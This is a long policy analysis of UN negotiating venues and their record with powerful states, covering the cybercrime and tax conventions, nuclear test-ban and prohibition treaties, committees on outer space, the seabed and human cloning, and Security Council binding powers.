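Some of the dispute is now about an additional protocol, which the Assembly gave the committee a mandate to negotiate when it adopted the convention. States will meet in January 2027 to consider one. China has proposed an offence of intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism and offences involving historical content, with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems. The EU, Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom want evidence of a gap in the law before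 states add any offence. Anjum and Abdalla agree, because nobody has yet seen how the convention works in practice.

At its January 2026 session, the committee also failed to agree on rules for non-governmental observers at future meetings of the parties. The Assembly had voted on almost the same question five years earlier.

### Many signatures and three ratifications

Global Issues initially counted 65 signatories to the UN cybercrime treaty at the Hanoi ceremony on 25 October 2025 (*Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime*, 2025). The count had reached 72 by the end of the event, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, which expected the treaty to quickly get the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force.

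By 4 December 2026, the UN Cybercrime Convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The signatories include Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and two-thirds of the EU's members. States can sign until 31 December 2026. A signature obliges a state only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, and ratification often requires new legislation.

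The three ratifications came with exceptions. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar does not consider itself bound by the three articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and intimate images, which it says conflict with Islamic law and its national legislation. Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have all opted out of the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, so no state has yet accepted the treaty's strongest means of enforcement.

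The United States did not block the convention's adoption, but it has not signed it. A State Department spokesperson told The Record after the Hanoi ceremony that the government was still reviewing the treaty. This matters for a convention on electronic evidence because many of the companies that hold the evidence are American. Other countries can still request data under older agreements, such as the Budapest Convention, but the new treaty places no duty on the United States.

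### The tax convention and the US walkout

The current negotiation of a UN tax treaty is a good test of whether majority voting can work when rich states object, though tax law has little to do with technologies that one actor can deploy alone. For decades the main forum for international tax rules was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries. In 2021 more than 135 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15% and a plan to reallocate some profits of the largest multinationals. The plan stalled, and developing countries argued that the OECD still neglected their interests (Bajpai 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

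Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, took the matter to the Assembly's Second (economic) Committee. In November 2023 the committee approved a resolution to start work on a framework convention, a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. The vote was 125 to 48, with nine abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions, Including Texts on International Tax Cooperation*. Most OECD members voted against. The United Kingdom had tried to change "framework convention" to "framework," but lost by 107 votes to 55.

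A first ad hoc committee spent 2024 writing the terms of reference. When the Second Committee voted on them in November 2024, 125 states were again in favour, but only nine were opposed and 46 abstained, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. The nine were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU's members had stopped voting no once it was clear that the talks would go ahead without their approval. They still objected, however, as shown by the 48 votes against the paragraph that adopted the terms.

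The negotiating committee first met on 3 February 2025. The US representative told it that the convention's goals were inconsistent with US priorities and that the United States would reject and oppose the outcome (Shrier 2025, *Statement at the Session for the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee*). The US delegates then left the room.

The committee spent the rest of the week mainly on voting rules. The African states preferred a simple majority. Most European states, along with Japan, Canada and others, wanted consensus, and Norway and Mexico proposed a two-thirds majority as a compromise. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025), an amendment to require consensus for all decisions failed by 98 votes to 42, with ten abstentions. The committee then agreed to try for consensus and, if that fails, to decide on protocols by a two-thirds majority.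 The Assembly's usual rules apply to the convention itself, so a simple majority is enough.

This split puts the easier rule on the general text and the harder one on the detailed duties. It may favour the African states less than it seems to. Several developing countries outside Africa did not support simple majority voting, and *A decision on decision making and no disputes on dispute resolution*, an analysis by the tax research centre ICTD, suggests that the two-thirds rule could even protect the African states from protocols they dislike. The 42 states that voted for consensus would fall just short of a blocking third, which is 47 out of 140 votes.

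As of December 2026, talks on the UN tax convention are on schedule. Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators have drafts of the convention and of two protocols, one on cross-border services and one on tax disputes. The sixth session runs in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December. Three more sessions will follow in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September.

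Delegates in Nairobi disagreed over hard questions that remain open, such as which country may tax a multinational's profits and how to define a wealthy individual. According to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), Sierra Leone complained that the draft article on taxing the rich "ensures effective discussion about taxation" because it asks governments only to "explore" measures. Removing the power to block has produced a draft on time but has not made states agree to strong duties.

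### Can a majority do without the United States?

In 2024, before it left the negotiations, the US government told the committee drafting the terms of reference that a text without consensus "is unlikely to provide material benefits to any country" (United States, 2024). Switzerland made a similar point about tax rules that many countries would not apply. Ghana and other African states replied that a consensus rule would keep developing countries on the margins, as earlier tax negotiations had done.

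Campaigners for the convention think the US absence may help. In Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*, its tax coordinator Tove Maria Ryding argues that the remaining states can reach a more ambitious agreement, and that American companies will have to obey the rules of any country where they want to do business.

Ryding's argument is plausible for tax. A government controls access to its own market and can tax sales there without US consent. The US government can still retaliate, and national taxes on digital services have already caused friction with it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that wants customers abroad, but not to solar geoengineering, because the state that deploys it needs nothing from the countries it affects.

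The cybercrime and tax negotiations also suggest that consensus on a final text does not reliably predict which states will join. The United States accepted the adoption of the cybercrime text and walked out of the tax talks, and as of December 2026 it has joined neither.

### The test-ban treaty and 44 vetoes

In 1996 the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, after India blocked it that August in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference works by strict consensus and had spent more than two years on the treaty. India objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to disarm by a fixed date, and that the treaty could not take effect unless India ratified it.

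After India had blocked the text in Geneva for weeks, Australia took it to the General Assembly, where India had one vote and no power to block. On 10 September the Assembly adopted it in resolution 50/245 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

Changing the venue did not let the Assembly change the terms on which the treaty would take effect. The text requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which took part in the Geneva talks and had nuclear power or research reactors, so any one of them can block its entry into force. Thirty years after the Assembly's vote, the treaty is still not in force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

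Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996. Since then, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced any, and only North Korea has tested this century. A monitoring network, with most of its more than 300 planned stations already working, detected all six North Korean tests. Supporters see the decline in testing as proof that a treaty can establish a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, before it becomes law.

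The timing weakens their case, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United Kingdom in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty existed. These countries had large stocks of proven designs and increasingly good computer simulations, so they gave up relatively little by ending tests. The treaty fits Downs and colleagues' argument that states often comply because they have promised what they were ready to do anyway. It probably made a return to testing more embarrassing, but nobody can say how many tests it prevented. Inspectors cannot demand access to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, which weakens enforcement.

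### The nuclear prohibition treaty and the argument about norms

The states behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons let it enter into force once any 50 states had ratified it, so no nuclear power could block it. The nuclear-armed states and every NATO member except the Netherlands stayed away from the negotiations in 2017. The conference adopted the text by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and one state abstaining.

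The treaty took effect in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state. The two treaties illustrate a tradeoff for drafters. If a treaty can't take effect until every state capable of deploying the technology joins, any one of them can block it, but a treaty that can take effect without them may bind only states that had no intention of deploying the technology.

Supporters of the prohibition treaty hope that a legal ban will gradually make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical and biological ones. They do not expect a nuclear power to disarm just because other countries voted for the treaty. The treaty bars its parties from helping anyone acquire nuclear weapons and from allowing the weapons on their territory. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make them. Supporters usually cite the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines as a precedent. The United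 States never joined that treaty, but it largely stopped using and exporting such mines for many years.

The five permanent members of the Security Council said in a 2018 joint statement that the treaty would not bind them and did not contribute to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind states without a treaty. They also argued that it ignored the security conditions that make nuclear deterrence necessary. Other critics add that public pressure works mainly in democracies, so a norm could restrain Western governments but not their rivals. The treaty's verification provisions are also limited, and it leaves states to decide later which authority will oversee the destruction of weapons.

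Events since 2017 have so far favoured the critics. No nuclear-armed state has given up its weapons, and China has roughly doubled its stockpile. The landmine precedent has weakened too. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, and the United States supplied landmines to Ukraine in 2024. A norm that states abandon when they feel threatened offers little protection in the situations where a government is most likely to act alone, though supporters can fairly reply that norms take decades to develop.

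Some technologies' norms can also survive more violations than others. The norm against nuclear testing survived six North Korean tests because each did limited physical harm and other countries did not follow. A norm against solar geoengineering could fail if a single actor deployed the technology.

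## What did ad hoc committees achieve on outer space, the seabed and human cloning?

The General Assembly set up ad hoc committees on outer space in 1958, on the deep seabed in 1967 and on human cloning in 2001. The work on space led to a treaty that every major space power has joined. The work on the seabed led to one that the United States never joined, and US regulators are now considering an application to mine the seabed outside that treaty. The talks on cloning ended in a non-binding declaration that 34 states voted against.

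The Assembly asked the committees on space and the seabed only to study their subjects, and replaced each with a longer-lasting committee after about a year. The cloning committee worked towards a treaty from the start.

### The boycott of the first space committee

Only the Soviet Union and the United States could put a satellite into orbit when the Assembly first debated outer space in 1958. In March the Soviet Union requested a debate on banning the military use of space and closing foreign military bases, most of them American. In September the United States requested a separate debate on scientific cooperation. The Assembly combined the two requests into one agenda item and sent it to the First Committee.

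The two sides moved closer during two weeks of debate that November, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of the Peaceful Use of Outer Space* (1958). The Soviet Union dropped its demand about bases, and the twenty sponsors of the Western draft added three Soviet proposals on research. They still disagreed about membership. The Soviet Union wanted a preparatory group of 11 states, four of them communist, while the Western draft named a committee of 18, three of them communist.

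Burma, India and the United Arab Republic (a union of Egypt and Syria) suggested asking the two powers to agree on an approach before anyone voted on a committee. Their proposal failed by 25 votes to 14, with 42 abstentions. The Soviet delegate then did not put his draft to a vote because he saw no chance of a unanimous decision. The First Committee approved the Western draft by 54 votes to 9, with 18 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on 13 December as resolution 1348.

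The Soviet Union called the new committee one-sided and refused to attend, as did Poland and Czechoslovakia. India and the United Arab Republic also stayed away because they thought the committee could do nothing useful without the Soviet Union, according to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*. That left 13 of the 18 members, including only one of the two capable states.

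According to URSI (1959), the international union for radio science, the committee first met on 6 May 1959, and the Secretary-General brought in experts from the International Council of Scientific Unions to help survey existing work on space. The committee's report that summer suggested that states might already accept a rule that space was open to all on equal terms. This idea later became part of the Outer Space Treaty, but the committee could not negotiate limits on Soviet activity in orbit while the Soviet Union stayed away.

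In December 1959 the UN General Assembly replaced its ad hoc committee on outer space with a 24-member Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. Seven of the members were communist states, which raised their share from 17% to 29%. The United States and the Soviet Union still argued about officers and voting rules, and the committee did not meet until November 1961, shortly before its members' first terms ran out. In 1962 the Soviet delegate told the committee that it was only starting its work.

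The argument about voting ended in March 1962, when the chair, Franz Matsch of Austria, announced that members would try to agree without voting. Consensus protected the Soviet Union from another defeat like that of 1958. It also let any member, however small, block a decision, but this was less likely in a committee of 28 than in a body open to all UN members. If each member had a 1% chance of objecting by mistake, at least one of the 28 would do so about 25% of the time, compared with 86% for today's 193 UN members.

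### How Washington and Moscow settled the Outer Space Treaty

The three-state proposal of 1958 lost the vote, but it describes later events fairly well. The committee made progress on law whenever the two powers had already agreed, and very little otherwise.

Two disagreements held up the legal work. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States was about to let private companies operate communications satellites. The Soviet Union also wanted to outlaw spy satellites, which the United States already relied on. They compromised on companies by allowing private activity if a state authorised, supervised and took responsibility for it. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to spy satellites after it began flying its own.

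In September 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union said they would not put nuclear weapons in orbit. On 17 October the General Assembly called on all states to refrain from doing so. On 13 December it unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for space, resolution 1962. American and Soviet diplomats had worked out the text in private, and other members of the space committee had little chance to change it.

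The Outer Space Treaty followed the same pattern. Both powers submitted drafts in June 1966, the committee's legal subcommittee worked through them that summer, and private talks settled the remaining points by December. The Assembly endorsed the treaty without opposition on 19 December. Governments signed it from 27 January 1967, and it took effect on 10 October, after five had ratified it. The five had to include the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so any of these three could have kept it from taking effect. The nuclear test-ban treaty gave that power to 44 states.

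The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes, and forbids states to claim territory in space. It also makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, including the satellites they launch.

As far as anyone knows, compliance with the ban on orbital weapons has been good. Countries gave up little by agreeing to it, since missiles on land and in submarines were more accurate and easier to control than warheads in orbit. The Soviet Union kept a missile designed to fly part of an orbit before coming down on its target, but American officials decided that this did not break the treaty because the weapon never completed an orbit. The treaty has no system for inspecting satellites. Since 2024 the United States has accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and that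 year Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on weapons in space.

The same committee later negotiated the Moon Agreement by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in 1979. The agreement would have made the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, with an international body to govern mining. But the treaty failed, with fewer than twenty parties and without China, Russia or the United States. In the 1980s US officials discussed leaving the committee, according to the Heritage Foundation's *How the U.N. Is Off Course in Outer Space*, a critical paper from a conservative think tank.

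### The seabed committee and the moratorium

In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, warned the Assembly that industrial countries would soon be able to mine the deep ocean floor and perhaps place weapons there. Companies were most interested in polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. Nobody could mine them commercially yet, and Pardo wanted rules in place before anyone could. The Assembly responded that December by setting up an ad hoc committee of 35 states.

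The ad hoc seabed committee held three sessions in 1968. On 21 December the Assembly voted 112 to none, with seven abstentions, to set up a standing committee of 42 states to continue the work, according to the UN General Assembly's *Examination of the question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes* (1968). The Assembly also endorsed the idea that seabed mining should benefit mankind as a whole.

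A year later the developing countries tried to stop seabed mining until states had agreed on an international system. Resolution 2574 D declared that, until then, states and companies were bound not to exploit the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. The Assembly adopted it on 15 December 1969 by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed*, 1969). That was 69% of the yes and no votes but just under half of the 126 members. Both superpowers voted against it, along with most of the countries whose companies were likely to mine. They did not accept that an Assembly resolution could create such a duty.

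The following day, the Assembly passed a resolution on a joint US–Soviet draft treaty to keep nuclear weapons off the seabed, by 116 votes to none with four abstentions (UN General Assembly, 1970). States signed the treaty in 1971, and it took effect in 1972. The capable states had proposed this treaty themselves, and it prohibited something that neither seriously planned to do. The moratorium came from other states and would have cost the capable states' companies money.

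No company has mined the international seabed commercially since 1969, but the moratorium probably had little to do with it. Several consortia developed equipment in the 1970s, and one raised several hundred tonnes of nodules from the Pacific in a 1978 test. Then metal prices fell, and mines on land remained cheaper.

### The Law of the Sea Convention and the changes of 1994

The standing committee had more success with general principles. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) called the international seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind. The Assembly adopted it that December by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, and the United States voted in favour. The Assembly then called a conference to write a treaty on the whole law of the sea.

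The conference lasted from 1973 to 1982. Delegates negotiated navigation, fishing, coastal zones and mining as one package, so that a country could accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another. They also agreed not to vote until they had exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. They followed this rule until the end, when President Reagan's government rejected the chapter on mining. It objected that companies would have to sell technology to a new international mining enterprise, that the treaty limited their production, and that the United States would have too little influence over decisions. The conference adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and West Germany abstained.

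By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to enter into force, but nearly all came from developing countries. Without the industrial states, the new International Seabed Authority would have had few mining companies to regulate and little money. The Assembly therefore adopted an agreement in July 1994 that rewrote the mining chapter. It ended the forced sale of technology and the limits on production, and it gave the United States a guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council if it joined.

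The agreement also changed how the 36-member Council votes. Four seats go to major consumers of the minerals, and four to the countries that have invested most in seabed mining. A substantive decision that goes to a vote needs two-thirds of the Council, but three of the four members in either group can block it. This gave rich countries much of the protection they had failed to get in 1982.

These concessions brought in almost every industrial state. China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom joined between 1994 and 1997. The Authority now has 172 member states, plus the European Union and three other members, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). President Clinton signed the 1994 agreement, but the US Senate has never voted on it or the convention. When members elected part of the Council in July 2026, Italy still promised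 to give up its seat if the United States joins.

The revision shows that a venue can win over capable states by changing the terms of a treaty that had failed to attract them. In exchange, developing countries gave up much of what they had won over the previous decade. They also had to wait almost 27 years after the UN set up the first seabed committee for a treaty to enter into force.

### US licensing outside the Seabed Authority

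In 1980, before the conference ended, the US Congress passed a law that lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine the international seabed. The law was a stopgap until there was a treaty, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The US government barely used it for four decades. NOAA issued four exploration licences, and the Environmental Law Institute counts no permits for commercial mining. Lockheed Martin still holds two of the licences, both from 1984.

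On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters, according to NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining*. On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules to let companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together. TMC USA, the American subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, applied for both the next day. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Two of the firm's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Seabed Authority that cover part of this area.

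At the start of December 2026, NOAA has not decided whether to certify this application. It had expected to decide by the end of October, but the company now expects an answer by mid-December, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). Certification would not allow mining to begin, because NOAA would still have to prepare an environmental impact statement and take more public comments before it could issue a permit.

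In May NOAA certified a separate application from TMC USA to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, according to *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*. Two conservation groups sued over this decision on 30 September, arguing that NOAA withheld documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

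No company has begun commercial deep-sea mining, according to Mother Jones' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). In November, the US government auctioned mining leases for more than 31 million acres off American Samoa. The leased areas are in US waters, where the International Seabed Authority has no jurisdiction.

### Whether the law forbids unilateral mining

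The US government says that the convention's mining rules do not bind a country that never joined. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, replies that any unilateral mining of the international seabed would violate international law. Who is right depends on whether the common heritage principle has become customary law.

Supporters of the Authority can point to its near-universal membership and to the US vote for the 1970 principles. The US government can reply that the principles did not specify which institution would control mining, and that it passed its own mining law in 1980 and voted against the convention in 1982. This history may matter because a state that consistently objects while a customary rule is forming is sometimes not bound by it. Both arguments are serious, and no court has ruled on them.

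In July 2026, the Authority's members considered asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the international court for the law of the sea, for a legal opinion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the request a potentially crucial step against the United States. Members all supported the Authority's exclusive control over seabed mining, but they could not reach consensus on the request and postponed the question until 2027. At the same meeting, US representatives said their government had not approved any of the applications.

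The Authority has more power over The Metals Company's other subsidiaries, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining, because both hold its contracts. In January 2026 it asked all 21 of its contractors whether they knew of anything that could put them in breach of their obligations, and all of them said no. The two subsidiaries also called the inquiry unlawful and brought cases against the Authority, the first contentious cases to come before the Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026).

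On 18 July the Chamber told the Authority to give both companies more information about the procedure behind the inquiry. The Chamber has not yet decided who is right. Greenpeace has raised the more direct concern that TMC USA's US application used data the subsidiaries had collected under their international contracts. If the Authority ended the contracts over this, the firm would lose its place in the international system but could still apply for US permits.

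Other governments may have more leverage, because The Metals Company has not decided where to process its nodules and is considering plants overseas. A country that belongs to the Authority could refuse to let the nodules in. That would raise the company's costs, but it would not stop mining if the United States built its own plants.

The Authority's slow progress also helps the company's case. It has worked on rules for commercial mining for more than a decade, and the Council still had a long list of open issues in July. By then 46 countries supported a moratorium or a pause until scientists know more about the damage, while other members wanted the rules finished quickly. Contractors have spent much less on exploration than they planned, which they blame on the lack of rules. A pause suits the 46 governments as long as every capable actor accepts the Authority, but it gives a company that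 does not want to wait a reason to leave.

### The cloning committee and the one-vote deferral

In 1997 researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, which made human cloning look possible. By 2001 a few doctors had publicly said they would try it. That August, France and Germany asked the General Assembly for a treaty against human reproductive cloning, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. In December the Assembly set up an ad hoc committee open to all UN members. No government defended reproductive cloning, so a quick treaty seemed likely.

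States disagreed instead about cloning for research, in which scientists make a cloned embryo and destroy it within days to obtain stem cells. Costa Rica, Italy, Spain, the United States and others wanted a treaty against all human cloning because they thought it wrong to create a human embryo in order to destroy it. They also warned that a partial ban would be hard to enforce, because once laboratories were making cloned embryos legally, nobody could be sure that no clinic had implanted one.

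Belgium, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and others wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. They thought that stem cells might lead to treatments for serious diseases, and that each country should decide about research for itself. France and Germany had proposed the narrower treaty because it covered what everyone already agreed on, and states could argue about research later. German law already prohibited both reproductive and research cloning, so the German government was not trying to protect its own laboratories.

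Opponents of research cloning refused to ban only reproductive cloning as a first step. They feared that such a treaty would make research cloning look acceptable. They also expected to lose bargaining power once the most popular part of the ban was law.

The ad hoc committee met for a week in early 2002 and a working group continued that autumn, but neither produced a text. By late 2003 the Sixth Committee had two rival drafts, one from Costa Rica for a total ban and one from Belgium for the narrower ban. Before it could vote on either, Iran moved on behalf of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference to postpone the debate for two years. The motion passed on 6 November by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. In December the full Assembly shortened the delay to one year.

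If a single state had switched its vote from yes to no, the Sixth Committee would have gone on to the drafts. Costa Rica's draft had many more sponsors and might well have won. But the countries doing the research could have refused to join any resulting treaty.

The two camps, still deadlocked in late 2004, agreed to give up on a treaty and negotiate a declaration from an Italian text. The Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 as resolution 59/280, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life." Supporters read this as a call for a total ban, but a government that saw no conflict between research and human dignity could read it differently.

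Belgium, China, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among the countries that voted against the declaration. Several said it would not change their policies, and it did not. British regulators had licensed research cloning in 2004 and continued to allow it. In the United States, which had voted for the declaration, scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

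Nobody has shown that a cloned child has ever been born. A company linked to a religious sect claimed such a birth in December 2002 but offered no proof. The UN declaration on human cloning had little to do with the lack of confirmed births, since dozens of countries have their own bans and the technique still looks unsafe.

In 2007 scientists reported a way to turn ordinary adult cells into stem cells similar to those taken from embryos. This removed much of the practical need for research cloning, so the argument about it became much less important, but states did not go back to negotiating the narrow treaty.

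### How the three committees compare

| | Outer space | Seabed | Human cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could act alone?** | The Soviet Union and the United States | Nobody in 1967, later a few industrial states and their companies | Potentially many fertility laboratories |
| **Who was in the room?** | 13 of 18 members in 1959, both superpowers from 1961 | 35 states at first, then 42, then nearly all states | All UN members |
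| **How did states decide?** | By majority in 1958, by consensus from 1962 | By majority in the Assembly, mostly by consensus at the conference | By majority, after failing to reach consensus |
| **How long did it take?** | 8 years to a treaty | 15 years to a treaty, nearly 27 until it was in force | 3 years to a declaration |
| **What came out?** | The Outer Space Treaty | The Law of the Sea Convention and the Seabed Authority | A non-binding declaration |
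| **Did capable states comply?** | Yes, as far as anyone knows | Yes so far, but the United States may soon permit mining | No on research; no proven case of reproductive cloning |

These three cases cannot show how often ad hoc committees succeed. All three come from the small group of technologies for which the Assembly set up a committee, and all left a long public record. The selection omits cases in which a powerful state prevented a committee from forming, so it probably makes the Assembly look more capable than it is.

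The superpowers' own interests make the cases even harder to interpret. The space committee may have succeeded because it worked by consensus, because both states capable of spaceflight were members, or because it asked little of them. The two superpowers might also have made the same promises to each other without the UN, as they later did when they agreed to limit missiles.

Comparisons within the cases are more informative. The Outer Space Treaty and the Moon Agreement came from the same committee under the same consensus rule, but the major space powers joined only the Outer Space Treaty. The Assembly's seabed votes of 15 and 16 December 1969 had opposite results for the superpowers. In each comparison the venue was the same, so it cannot explain the difference. The capable states joined when they had little to lose from a text and stayed out when it threatened something they valued.

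Superpower interest alone was not enough either. In January 1946 the Assembly's first resolution created a commission to control atomic energy, with the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Both had a strong interest in the subject, but they could not agree on whether international inspection should start before or after the United States gave up its bombs. The commission stopped meeting in 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

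The UN did add to the superpowers' bargain on space by opening it to countries that could not yet launch anything. Japan ratified the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, when it had to give up almost nothing to accept the rules, and launched its first satellite in 1970. A treaty between only the United States and the Soviet Union would not have bound Japan.

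## Can the Security Council bind a state or company that would act alone?

The Security Council can bind states without their consent, and it has used this power to require every government to pass laws against the financing of terrorism and the private trade in weapons of mass destruction. Its orders have had less effect on states determined to build such weapons themselves, and it cannot bind any of its five permanent members against their will. Governments were already arguing about the veto in 1946, when they tried to put atomic energy under international control.

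### The Baruch Plan and punishment without a veto

The UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the Assembly set up in January 1946, reported to the Security Council. Its members were Canada and the eleven states then on the Council. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time.

On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. He built on an earlier US government report but added penalties for violators that no state could veto, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, which enriched uranium for American bombs. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

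Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later by proposing a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy their stocks within three months. This would have disarmed the United States first and left enforcement to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet delegates later described Baruch's proposed authority as a trust that the United States would control because it could always count on a majority.

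On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Several of the ten had doubts. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had complained privately that the Americans were inflexible, and at one point only Australia and Brazil backed Baruch's demand for an immediate decision, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. The report then went to the Security Council, where in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the Commission's work.

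Historians disagree about whether better terms could have succeeded. Some blame Baruch's insistence on denying violators a veto over their punishment. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier US report, thought the language on punishment added nothing to a treaty and would almost certainly drive the Soviet Union away. The United States also kept making bombs during the talks, which gave Soviet officials little reason to trust a plan that let the Americans disarm last.

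Soviet archives suggest that the terms of the Baruch Plan mattered less than Stalin's determination to build a bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that a scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. But he had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Gromyko's recollection fits the timing of the programme, though it is not proof.

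Removing the veto would have solved only part of the problem. If the Soviet Union had secretly built a bomb, a majority could have voted to punish it, but other states would still have had to risk war with a great power to carry out the punishment.

### From a threat to the peace to sanctions

The United Nations Charter does not define the "threat to the peace" that the Council must find before it can bind states, and the Council has applied the term broadly, including to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa in 2014. The Council could also apply it to a dangerous deployment of a new technology. A government cannot avoid enforcement measures by calling the matter domestic, because Article 2 exempts those measures from the Charter's protection of domestic affairs.

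The Council usually creates a committee of all fifteen members to run its sanctions, and often a small panel of experts to investigate violations. The veto applies to some steps, while others need every member's agreement.

| Step | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Put a subject on the agenda | Nine members, with no veto |
| Find a threat to the peace | Nine members and no permanent member against |
| Order duties, sanctions or force | Nine members and no permanent member against |
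| Add a name to a sanctions list | All fifteen members, in the committee |
| Appoint the experts | All fifteen members, in the committee |
| Renew the experts' mandate | Nine members and no permanent member against |
| Lift sanctions that have no end date | Nine members and no permanent member against |

Sanctions without an end date are hard to remove, because any permanent member can veto a resolution to lift them. The expert panel that monitors them usually has a mandate of about a year, so a permanent member can end the panel by vetoing its renewal. A state can therefore remain under sanctions after the UN has stopped investigating violations.

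The Council has no police or army of its own. *Chapter VII* of the UN Charter provides for agreements in which members make troops available, but no member has ever signed one. When the Council wants force used, it authorises willing governments to use it, as it did against Iraq in 1990. Governments also carry out its sanctions through their own customs officers, banks and courts.

### Laws that every state must pass

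Until 2001 the Council mostly used its binding powers against particular states or armed groups. On 28 September that year, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had joined, and the resolution made them binding on all the others.

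The Council used the same method for weapons in 2004. A Pakistani scientist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through companies in several countries. Some of those countries had weak export laws, and the main weapons treaties dealt chiefly with governments. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, has three main requirements:

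- States must not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, or from helping others to do so.
- They must control the related materials, with secure storage, border checks, export licences and penalties.

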